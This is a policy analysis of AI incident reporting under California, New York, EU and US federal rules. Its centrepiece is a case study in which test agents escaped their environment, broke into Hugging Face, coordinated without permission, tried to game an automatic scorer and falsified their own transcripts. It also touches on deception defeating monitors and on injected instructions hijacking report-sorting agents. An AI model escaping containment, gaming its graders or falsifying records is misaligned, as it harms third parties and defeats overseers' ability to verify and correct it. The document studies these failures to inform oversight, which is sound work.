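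It could also add random noise to each figure, which is called differential privacy. Statisticians choose enough noise that the published figure would look much the same with or without any single report. At one common setting, the figure would be off by at least two about 22% of the time. Hiding two reports from the same company would take twice as much noise, and the figure would then be off by at least two about 47% of the time. An error of two hardly matters in a count of 300, but it makes a count of three almost useless.

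Readers can also combine publications. The Attorney General must publish aggregated information about employees' reports starting on the same date, and one event may appear in both documents. If each document shows a single case in 2027, readers may guess that an employee reported the same incident as the company, and the company will have a reason to look for that employee. The two offices should agree on their categories before either publishes.

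Incident counts can also help attackers. A table showing that most cases of deception defeated the same type of monitor would not identify any company, but an attacker could use it to choose which companies' defences to try first. This is an example of what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. The Office could safely give the Legislature the number of incidents and the share that developers had repaired, and share the breakdown by type of monitor only with people who build monitors.

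### Attacks that use the reporting system

The examples so far assume honest reports, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone could file false ones to extract information from the published totals. Suppose the Office withholds any figure below five, and an attacker submits four invented incidents of the same type. If the annual report then gives a figure for that type, the attacker learns that at least one other report exists. California is partly protected because its annual report covers only incidents that the Office has reviewed, and the Office can ignore reports from the public. But a plausible fake could fool a reviewer, so the Office should confirm an incident with the developer before counting it.

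Pustozerova and colleagues also describe an attacker who targets a system in the hope that its owner's mandatory report will disclose trade secrets or other confidential information. This would be difficult under SB 53, since an ordinary break-in is not a critical safety incident and a short statement would reveal little. It would be easier under a law that covered more incidents and required complete logs. Such a law should separate what a developer has to preserve from what it has to hand over, a distinction Pustozerova and colleagues also draw.

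They would also prefer standardised reports to avoid narrative text, and they recommend categories broad enough that each contains enough reports. This would suit the published version, but experience in aviation suggests that investigators lose a lot without the narrative. The only narrative SB 53 requires is the short and plain statement. The Office would do better to keep that statement for its own reviewers and publish only the categories.

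Even the narrative could contain an attack if the Office used AI agents to sort incoming reports. Pustozerova and colleagues note that attackers could exploit weaknesses in such agents to make them disclose information. The Office's agent might also follow hijacking instructions quoted in a report.

### A confidential annex

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes a confidential annex on insider threats that could solve some of these problems, although the guide concerns regular summaries of internal risk, not incident reports. Developers would send the annex to regulators separately. It would include how the company decides who gets access to its models, how it monitors them and how it vets its staff. A malicious employee could use that information to avoid detection. The guide points out that, for the same reason, companies rarely publish the results of penetration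 tests, in which they hire people to break into their systems.

The guide also asks developers to explain any evidence they leave out, because readers cannot otherwise tell a deliberate omission from a gap in the assessment. It argues that confidentiality alone should not be a reason to withhold important safety information from a regulator with the legal authority to see it.

An incident report could use the same structure. The main part of the Larch report would contain the four items, written so that officials could send it to the Governor or the Legislature without further cuts. The annex would contain the method and the relevant logs, all subject to the need-to-know rule. Officials would not have to redact the report in a hurry each time they shared it, and the engineers who wrote it would decide what went in the annex, since they understand the material best.

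Developers might put embarrassing facts in the annex along with the dangerous ones, so the Office should be able to move a passage back into the main report. A collection of annexes would be an obvious target for thieves. The Office could reduce that risk by leaving each annex with its developer and taking only a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file. If the developer later altered the file, the code would no longer match. But a hash cannot show that the file was originally complete, so it would work best alongside occasional inspections.

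### New York's version

New York copied much of SB 53 into its own law, the RAISE Act. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, who introduced them in an amending bill on 6 January 2026. The current text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), dates from 3 April 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

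The amended act has the same definition of a critical safety incident, the same four items and the same rule on redacting published documents. The differences mostly concern speed and secrecy:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident occurred |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours |
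| Who may read reports on internal use | Staff with a "specific need to know" | Staff "authorized to know" |
| Security risks when passing a report on | Officials must "strongly consider" them | Officials "may consider" them |
| First annual report | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |

New York's wording on access is weaker because a manager can authorise a whole department to read something, whereas a need to know depends on each person's task. New York's officials can also pass on a report without considering the security risks. However, the New York State Senate's amending bill explicitly keeps a report exempt from the state's disclosure law after the office sends it to another government body.

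California and New York may both accept compliance with a suitable federal reporting rule in place of their own. California could accept a federal rule that doesn't give the state a copy of the report, while New York requires developers to send it a copy whenever they report to the federal authorities. If a federal agency demands full technical details, New York will receive them too, and its act's access rule covers only reports on internal use.

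In New York, a large developer that fails to report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that the act still gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting, and they want the state to make reporting cheaper. They also note that AI incidents have no agreed reporting standard. Without one, California and New York could publish different totals for the same year just because their reviewers classified the incidents differently.

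### Is a short report enough?

The main advantage of a short report is that hackers cannot steal a prompt from the Office, and officials cannot forward it by mistake, if the developer never sent it. This matters more in California because its rules on access are so loose. A short report is also quick to write, so a company has less reason to delay it.

A short report is much less useful for finding out why something went wrong. "Larch concealed some of its activity from a monitor, and we have retrained it" could describe a fault in Larch's training, an error in its permissions or a badly designed monitor. Each needs a different remedy, and only the last might concern every other company that bought the same monitor. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend saving everything an AI agent had in front of it when an incident occurred, because manipulated input may disappear as soon as the task ends.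 They note that EU law requires developers to keep some logs for six months, but that even this may be too short to catch an attack that builds up slowly. SB 53 doesn't require developers to keep any logs of an incident or to amend their reports when they learn more, though they may amend them.

Officials also need evidence to check a developer's account, and the four items that a developer writes about itself give them very little to verify. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the idea behind SB 53 as trusting companies to manage risks while giving the government the means to verify their claims. It concludes that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One member of the paper's writing group has since joined the Office and another has joined Anthropic.

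The short statement works well as a first notice, especially under New York's 72-hour deadline, when engineers may not yet know the cause. California should keep it, but also require developers to preserve the evidence and give the Office the right to send a specialist to examine it at the developer's premises. The hazardous details would then stay with a company that already has them. The specialist could report the cause and say which other developers need a warning. The state would need only a few people with the right expertise as long as reports remained rare.

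They may not remain rare. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The recommendations, which are not yet law, came out on 18 November and call for wider incident reporting, independent testing and a power to order emergency shutdowns. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of recent cases in which models escaped their testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms.

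If each of those cases had to be reported, the annual counts would be larger, and a company would find it harder to work out what its rivals had filed. But many of the reports would describe working exploits against systems their owners had not yet repaired. If a customer's agent broke into another company, the case would not concern internal use, so California's need-to-know rule would not cover the report.

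## The OpenAI agents' breach of Hugging Face and EU reporting

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. OpenAI had not asked them to. California officials said the breach did not meet their state's reporting threshold, but OpenAI notified the EU, whose rules call for much more technical detail than California's.

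### What each company published

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, described an intrusion that an autonomous AI system had carried out from start to finish. Hugging Face reported that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. It also outlined the weakness the intruder had used and advised users to replace their access tokens. By then the company had closed the weakness and told law enforcement, but it did not know whose model was behind the attack.

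Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, and others on a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had been measuring how well they could hack, with its usual safeguards reduced. OpenAI said it published early to help defenders understand the incident and to show what models can now do. It held back details of the vulnerabilities until its investigation ended. One of the vulnerabilities was in Artifactory, a program for storing software packages. OpenAI had told the vendor privately, and named the product publicly a week later.

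OpenAI's full report followed on 26 August. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found it notably less technical than the account Hugging Face had released on 29 July. Hugging Face's account included lines of code and evidence from its own systems, while OpenAI's 37-page report was almost all prose and left out the messages between agents that OpenAI staff had already shown at a security conference.

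Part of this difference makes sense because Hugging Face was describing weaknesses in its own service, which it had repaired. Other companies run their own copies of Artifactory, so its flaws stay useful to attackers until each company installs the patch. OpenAI described the Artifactory flaws in words, without working code, after reporting them to the vendor and helping to test the repairs. CERT/CC recommends much the same limit for software flaws.

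OpenAI also left out the prompt its researchers had given the agents, and did not answer when Forlini asked about it. This omission is harder to defend on safety grounds, because the test comes with standard prompts that a developer can use or adapt, and knowing which one OpenAI chose would hardly help anyone break into a company. Disclosing the prompt would help readers judge whether the instructions had pushed the agents towards cheating.

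One affected service appears in the report only as "Organization 1". The agents had used a customer's account there to store files. Leaving out a third party's name can spare it bad publicity, but does little to stop an exploit from spreading.

### How the companies matched their evidence

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. OpenAI did not yet suspect its own agents, which had finished their attack four days earlier.

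According to OpenAI, an internal alert on 19 July led its staff to Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had left on the outside account. When OpenAI told Hugging Face the next day, Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because it knew an intruder had taken them. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account in its own investigation.

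Neither company could safely have published a list of stolen credentials, and without such details they might have kept investigating separately. A body that received a report from each company could have matched the two, but only if both reports identified the credentials. A short statement of the kind California requires would probably not include that information. Instead of the credentials themselves, the companies could send a cryptographic hash of each one, which would let the receiving body look for matches without being able to log in.

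OpenAI had earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents in a hacking test. They decided the test did not need to stop, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports. On 5 July staff found that someone had gained administrator control of Artifactory. They took it offline, reported the flaw to the vendor on 6 July and restarted the tests on 7 July. The agents found a different flaw the next day.

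The company that could fix the flaw therefore received the hazardous detail within a day or so. The public learned only after the breach that agents had taken control of a server during a test, although that fact was much safer to disclose.

### Why California and the EU differed

The breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so California's law could cover it only if a model had deceived its developer in a way that showed a higher catastrophic risk. In July, Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) expressed doubt that the breach qualified, partly because nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Illinois and New York use California's definition.

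Evidence of concealment came out on 26 August, when outside investigators reported that agents had tried to falsify records of their own actions. This might still not meet the catastrophic risk requirement, but it supports Arnold and Llerena's complaint that, under these laws, a developer doesn't have to file a report until it knows the answers the report would help officials find.

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* has a broader criterion. It covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the EU's category for the most capable ones. Their developers must document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which supervises these models within the European Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate. *Recital 115*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions incidents caused by a model's development as well as its use, which fits an incident during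 an internal test.

Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this breach was reportable but that future ones may not be. An incident involving only a prototype that its developer never sells, for example, could be harder to classify. In this breach, one of the two models was a commercial product.

### What the Code of Practice asks for

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets deadlines for this duty, counted from when a developer becomes aware of its model's involvement in an incident. (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI.) The Code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with Article 55.

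| What the model led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, so under the five-day rule a first report would have been due by 25 July.

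The first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of the model's involvement, and what the developer has done or wants the authorities to do. The developer then sends an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report adds any related near misses and a root cause analysis. This analysis includes the inputs used, a description of the model's outputs, and any safeguards that failed.

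Most of the hazardous detail would therefore come in the final report. If someone had used the invented Larch model's answer in an attack, the analysis would have to cover the jailbreak and the answer about the pathogen. The Code calls only for a "description" of outputs, so Larch's developer could reasonably explain what the answer made possible without copying it. But reports have to be more detailed for more severe incidents.

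The Code mentions a "sufficiently secure channel", chosen by the AI Office, for the separate reports that developers file on each model, but its measures on incident reports mention no such channel. Those measures allow redaction only where other EU law requires it, so a developer that wants to keep a working exploit out of its incident report has no clear provision to rely on.

The duty took effect on 2 August 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to enforce it began a year later. That was 12 days after OpenAI announced its agents' involvement.

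### Who may read the technical account

The EU AI Act's *Article 78* requires authorities to keep what they receive confidential, to protect interests such as trade secrets, investigations, public security and national security. They may request only data that is "strictly necessary", must protect it against hackers, and must delete it once they no longer need it. A regulation amending the Act came into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. It left the wording of Article 78 unchanged, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows.

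| Reader | Access under the Act and the Code |
|---|---|
| AI Office | Receives the reports and can demand further information |
| National authorities | Receive the reports where applicable, under the same duty of confidentiality |
| Regulators outside the EU | May receive confidential information under an agreement that guarantees adequate protection |
| Other developers | Have no right to the reports, though authorities may issue warnings |
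| The public | Gets summaries of developers' safety frameworks and model reports in some cases, but the Code does not provide for publishing incident reports |

These rules protect reports better than California's in some respects, because they cover every incident report and limit how long authorities keep the data. But Article 78 does not restrict access to a report to the individual officials who need to see it. It requires a security clearance only for staff who examine technical documents on certain AI systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities have developed themselves.

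The system is weakest at informing other developers. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, an 18 September policy brief from the research institute GovAI, finds that the EU does not require developers to routinely share the lessons of an incident across the industry, nor does it require an independent investigation. A competitor running similar tests could learn about the Hugging Face breach from OpenAI's public report, but only because OpenAI chose to publish one.

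Article 78 explicitly leaves authorities free to circulate warnings, so the AI Office could tell other developers to check whether agents in separate tests can communicate, without passing on OpenAI's report. However, the AI Office is not required to issue such a warning. GovAI recommends requiring developers to plan their repairs, checking that they carry them out, and ensuring that others learn from the incident.

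### What investigators need

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) traces incidents to three kinds of cause: problems with the system, such as its training or standing instructions; circumstances, such as someone planting instructions in an email that the agent reads; and the agent's errors in understanding or deciding. Investigators need several kinds of evidence to tell these causes apart, and each kind can contain hazardous information.

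| Evidence | What it can show | What could help an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | What the agent received and did, and in what order | Working attack commands and live credentials |
| Reasoning records | Whether the agent misunderstood its task or knowingly went beyond it | Ideas for attacks, including some the agent never tried |
| System documents and access | Whether training, instructions or surrounding code caused the fault | How the developer's monitors and filters work |
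| Tool details | Whether the agent had too much access or used faulty software | Unrepaired flaws in products that other companies use |

Reasoning records, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting, changed the explanation of this incident. In July, OpenAI wrote that its agents had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to their test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents could already produce the answers. According to the investigation, the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make it accept answers they had obtained by cheating.

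A developer that believed the first explanation might respond only by hiding the answers better, but the second suggests that it also needs to deal with models that try to deceive whoever grades them.

Even a complete set of logs may be unreliable. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, all in small-scale tests, and could not rule out that it had missed others. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct them. GovAI wants the law to specify what data developers must keep. A useful rule would require exact times and a copy that the agents cannot alter.

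Analysing the evidence can create a further leak. Hugging Face first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because the logs contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. METR had similar trouble until OpenAI gave it a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the hacking filters. An authority that expects to receive such logs should have a suitable model on its own secure machines beforehand, or its analysts may send the evidence to an outside company.

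### Inspection at the developer's premises

OpenAI let three investigators from METR and Redwood work at its offices for a total of six days. They read about 1,300 transcripts, interviewed nine researchers and analysed more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and about 700 had joined the attack.

The first visit lasted two days and relied on about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a much larger set. To check how much was still missing, the investigators chose 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript each had come from. An official who had received the first 285 transcripts by email would have found it much harder to notice the gaps or to question the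 person who had selected the transcripts.

The terms still gave OpenAI a great deal of control. It set the dates under investigation, and the agreed scope excluded its safeguards, its response and the extent of the security damage. METR could not run the prototype that had led the attack because OpenAI had locked it away. METR took no fee, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credits. It stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that some of its drafting and redaction choices were influenced by a worry that developers might stop inviting investigators.

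The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to search training data for similar behaviour. It also suggests removing parts of that data experimentally to see whether the behaviour changes. This work would be easier to arrange at the developer's premises, where the data and computers already are.

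The EU has most of the powers it would need. The AI Office can request any information necessary to check compliance, and can fine a developer for a misleading answer. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. For the police and migration systems mentioned above, Article 78 already requires technical documents to stay at the authority that developed the system. Inspectors can examine these documents, but they can also take copies.

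For the most hazardous material, the AI Office could adopt the same arrangement but inspect evidence on site, as California could, instead of taking copies. The Code already calls for developers to keep incident documentation for at least five years. On-site inspection would also suit Article 78's instruction to collect as little as possible. But the evidence would remain with the company under investigation, so inspectors should choose what to look at and take a hash of each file on their first visit.

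### How much can be made public

METR's report is a good test case because it exists in two versions. The private version for OpenAI contained over 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 to protect its intellectual property, so METR paraphrased others and marked each paraphrase with curly brackets. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general terms of the work. In return, the first page carried a statement that, except where noted, the cuts included nothing important to the conclusions.

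Readers can therefore see where much of the missing material was, and they have an outsider's assessment of whether it mattered. They can also see that OpenAI set the limit for a commercial reason, so a regulator that read the public version would have no safety reason to accept the same cuts.

In September 2026 OpenAI introduced a framework for publishing its misalignment reports, which describe models acting against their developers' intentions. The August documents suggest that such a framework needs rules on who may remove material, whether readers can see that it was removed, and whether someone outside the company has checked the reason. Without such rules, a developer that writes, edits and publishes its own reports can leave out an embarrassing prompt as easily as a dangerous exploit.

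Arnold and Llerena argue for telling the public more. They list questions that outsiders were asking in July, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice and whether it had seen similar behaviour before. Many of the best questions came from academics, sceptics and employees of rival companies. Most of the answers would not help an attacker. The missed warning of 27 June is probably one of the most useful facts in OpenAI's report for other developers, and describing it reveals no exploit.

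Openness also carries security risks. A detailed account can expose customers who have not installed a patch. Even without the exploits, a description of how hundreds of agents divided up the work might help someone organise a deliberate attack, and OpenAI warns that attackers may adopt such groups of agents. This second risk seems smaller because the agents worked out their methods without human help, and an attacker with an equally capable model may not need the description. The description could matter more to attackers with weaker models.

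The exploits and raw transcripts should stay with the people who repair the software or investigate the incident. The dates, instructions, missed alerts and broad causes can be public, and the AI Office shouldn't have to rely on a developer choosing to publish them.

Earlier reporting to officials would also help. GovAI proposes extending compulsory reporting to near misses and to incidents during testing, which would probably have covered the loss of control that OpenAI discovered on 5 July. The agents broke into Hugging Face six days later. A regulator could not have investigated in that time, but an official could have asked why OpenAI was about to restart the tests.

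## Nuclear-weapons information, security clearances and US federal reporting

The EU's confidentiality rules protect an incident report once a developer has sent it to the authorities. US law treats facts about how to build a nuclear weapon as secret from the moment somebody works them out, even if that person has never spoken to an official. The US government has decades of experience in letting a few people use such facts while keeping them from everyone else, and it has drawn on that experience to help Anthropic build a safeguard for Claude. Most of its arrangements for receiving AI incident reports in general date from the second half of 2026, and they are unfinished.

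### Secret from the moment it exists

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes only data that the government has removed from the category. Lawyers often call Restricted Data "born secret" because the definition applies no matter who produced the data.

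Under Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, most other American secrets become classified only when an authorised official classifies them, and the government must own, produce or control the information. The order also sets dates for declassification, normally within 25 years, but Restricted Data has no such date.

The Department of Energy claims in its regulations the power to classify nuclear information that private parties produce without a government contract. It has rarely used this power. In the best-known example, in 2001, it classified parts of a laser method that an Australian company had developed for enriching uranium.

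Suppose the question that got past Larch's safeguards had been about a nuclear weapon instead of a pathogen, and Larch, the fictional chat assistant, had answered it correctly. Under the department's interpretation, the answer would be Restricted Data as soon as Larch wrote it, even though neither the tester nor the developer had ever seen a classified document. No court appears to have ruled on whether the definition covers model-generated text.

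The tester would struggle to find out whether the answer was secret. Officials who know the classified facts normally refuse to say whether public information is accurate, because either confirming or denying it would give information away. Even a denial would help someone trying to correct the error.

A tester who sends a warning to the government is unlikely to be committing a crime, since the main offence in the Act requires intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or reason to believe the disclosure will do so. But if the tester attached the answer to an ordinary email, officials might have to find and clean every computer that stored it. A reporting form that tells people to wait for a secure channel should therefore name the Department of Energy as the contact for nuclear answers.

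### The Progressive case

In 1979 the US government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The article's writer, Howard Morland, had no security clearance. He had read published material, toured nuclear plants and interviewed people in the industry, and he wanted to show that excessive secrecy was preventing public debate about weapons policy.

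The government conceded that much of the article was already public, but argued that Morland had combined concepts in a way nobody had published and that the combination was Restricted Data. Judge Robert Warren accepted this and blocked publication on 26 March. He did not think the article would let someone build a bomb in a basement, but believed it could help a medium-sized country develop one sooner. He therefore found that public facts could still give what jailbreak assessments call uplift.

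The order held for less than six months. Officials had mistakenly declassified a report containing relevant details and placed it on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library, where researchers found it. Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who followed the case, wrote a letter setting out similar ideas, and a newspaper in Madison printed it on 16 September. The government dropped the case the next day, so no higher court decided whether the law can constitutionally silence someone who used only public sources. By suing, the government had also revealed to everyone interested in hydrogen bombs that Morland was close to the truth.

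The case suggests why redacting a model's answer can be difficult. A model can combine scattered public sources far faster than Morland did, and a reviewer may find that every sentence of its answer appears in some textbook. If the danger lies in the combination, the reviewer can't remove it by deleting a single sentence. Executive Order 13526 addresses the same problem for ordinary secrets by letting officials classify a compilation of unclassified items when it reveals something the items do not reveal separately.

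Secrecy also made the case hard to contest. Morland and the magazine's editors refused security clearances, partly because clearances would have restricted what they could write later, so they could not read some of the evidence against them. Anthropic made a milder version of this complaint about the export-control directive against Fable 5.

### How Anthropic got a safeguard without the secrets

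The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, began testing Claude in April 2024. Anthropic described the result in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* (2025) and an accompanying technical account.

Anthropic made a Claude model available on a Top Secret computer system. NNSA staff could compare its answers there with classified knowledge and ask questions they could not have typed into the public version, because a precise question can itself reveal a secret. They also tested later models and gave Anthropic feedback, but the findings remain unpublished.

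After about a year of testing, the NNSA wrote a list of risk indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear power, medicine or policy. Anthropic's Marina Favaro told Wired that the list is controlled but not classified (Gault 2025, *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*). Anthropic's engineers could therefore work from it without security clearances, and other companies could use it too.

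Anthropic turned the indicators into a classifier and tested it on several hundred artificial prompts, some harmful and some harmless, so it did not have to show officials its users' conversations. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms. Anthropic summarised the result as 96% accuracy.

If the two percentages describe the same test, roughly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful (0.04 ÷ 0.052 ≈ 0.77). The harmful share of real traffic is far smaller. If there were a million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects and 50 harmful ones, a classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in a thousand would catch about 47 of the harmful ones and raise 1,000 false alarms. A test with 100 harmless prompts would have about a 90% chance of producing no false alarms and so missing this problem.

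Anthropic found some false alarms after it began running the classifier on part of Claude's traffic. Events in the Middle East had led people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of their conversations. A second system that summarises related conversations together helped reviewers see that these were harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who were trying harmful prompts without knowing it was in use. The last result is encouraging, but it is little evidence of how often the classifier misses a careful attacker.

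Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Gault that testing a model that had never been trained on sensitive nuclear data could not show that the NNSA's questions were comprehensive. Her objection applies more strongly to claims that Claude is safe than to the classifier, which identifies the topic of a conversation and can work even when the model has little nuclear knowledge. Outsiders can't settle the matter because they can't see the indicators or the test results.

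The method could still be useful to bodies that receive incident reports. People who are allowed to know the secret test the model, then give engineers a working rule without explaining why it works. If the nuclear version of the Larch report reached the NNSA, its staff could add an indicator to the list and send the new list to every developer without including Larch's answer. They could also keep a secret set of test prompts, run each developer's filter on it and return only a score.

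The rule itself needs protection, because an attacker can learn from a list of indicators which subjects worry the government, and could gradually work out what is in a secret test from repeated scores. The method suits nuclear weapons unusually well because the government employs most of the experts and the harmful subject is fairly narrow. It would work less well for a jailbreak that unlocks many subjects at once, since the engineers fixing it usually need to see its wording.

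### How a clearance works

If an engineer at Larch's developer had to read the nuclear answer itself, she would need a security clearance. She couldn't simply apply for one. The process would run roughly as follows:

1. **Sponsorship.** A government agency or a contractor that already has clearance puts her forward because of a particular job. Her company normally needs its own clearance as well, which involves a check on foreign ownership and influence.
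2. **Background check.** She fills in a long form about her foreign contacts, finances, past addresses and drug use. Investigators check her records and interview people who know her, and officials decide whether to trust her. The Department of Energy has its own clearances, L and the more demanding Q, for access to Restricted Data.
3. **Need-to-know.** Her repair work gives her a reason to read the Larch answer. A colleague with a Q clearance who works on billing may not read it.
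4. **Approved rooms and networks.** She leaves her telephone outside and reads the answer in a secure room, on a computer that has no connection to the internet. If she wants to test Larch with it, someone has to copy the model onto the classified system.
5. **A tear-line version.** The authors of the classified report write a second account for readers without clearances, below a mark called the tear line. On paper, an official could literally tear it off.

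For the Larch report, the part above the line would contain the answer and an expert's explanation of why it is accurate. The part below might read: "Version 4 gave accurate sensitive information on a nuclear subject. Add indicators 12 and 15 to the filter, then request a test." Her colleagues could make the repair from the lower part alone.

Intelligence agencies use tear lines mainly to share information while hiding where it came from. The origin of a weapons-relevant report is often harmless, but its authors have to hide the technical substance while sharing what to do about it. An official used to intelligence tear lines could remove the source's name and leave the dangerous sentence in.

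Most jailbreak reports don't require a clearance, because danger alone doesn't make a private tester's finding classified. However, an agency may classify its own assessment of the finding, for instance if it explains how an attacker could use the jailbreak against military systems. Even though the developer has the jailbreak, it then could not read why the government is concerned about it.

### What clearances cost

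Top Secret clearances took about eight months on average in late 2024, far longer than Anthropic took to repair Fable 5. Clearances can therefore help with an urgent incident only if the developer already has engineers with clearances, and small developers may never have had a reason to sponsor any.

The system also excludes much of the AI workforce. Only US citizens can hold a full clearance, although officials can occasionally give a foreigner limited access. MacroPolo, a think tank, found that 38% of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than in the US. Some will have since become citizens, but at many developers the person who best understands a filter may not be allowed to learn why it failed. Independent researchers are unlikely to find a sponsor for a clearance, and holding one could require them to let officials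 review their publications for the rest of their lives.

Officials also classify too much. Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, said that three-quarters of the classified material he read should not have been classified. Officials may lose their careers for releasing a dangerous page but rarely face any consequence for hiding a harmless one. Executive Order 13526 forbids classifying information to conceal mistakes or prevent embarrassment, but people without access can seldom tell when this has happened.

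Some problems appear only later, when engineers have to maintain a filter they don't fully understand. Suppose Larch's engineers add indicators 12 and 15 to the filter without knowing the reason. A year later, medical students complain that Larch refuses questions about radiation treatment, and a new engineer loosens indicator 12. Nobody on the team can judge whether the change is safe. A developer could avoid this by sending every such change to one cleared engineer, or back to the NNSA for a new score, but either would delay routine maintenance.

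### The federal reporting routes

The nuclear arrangements cover a tiny share of AI incidents. In 2026, the federal government began building several reporting routes for other incidents, which differ in what they cover.

| Route | What it covers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability clearinghouse (Gold Eagle) | Flaws in software | Launched in July; voluntary |
| Super Intelligence Force's demand | Incidents involving a developer's models | Announced in October; consequences unspecified |
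| Emil Michael's reporting process | Breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems | No published version |
| Practices from NIST, NSA and CISA | Agents that exceed their instructions, and near misses | Published in October; voluntary |

The clearinghouse comes from an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form a body that would coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and organise repairs, with help from AI companies that volunteered. When the White House launched it in mid-July, the administration had not specified which agency would run it from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Geller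 (2026) reported in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts thought the government had promised too much but that the scheme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

The clearinghouse does not suit the Larch report, because it would cover an exploit that Larch wrote for someone's database but not the wording that led Larch to write it.

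The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force named for the administration's term for advanced AI, is led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It took up incidents involving the models themselves after Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form had failed to load. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the task force's response as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

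Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reported that the task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that the task force's leaders warned they would not tolerate "delayed notification". At the task force's first formal meeting, on 15 October, Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, was assigned to design a system to give the government early warning. Attendees discussed no new laws or rules.

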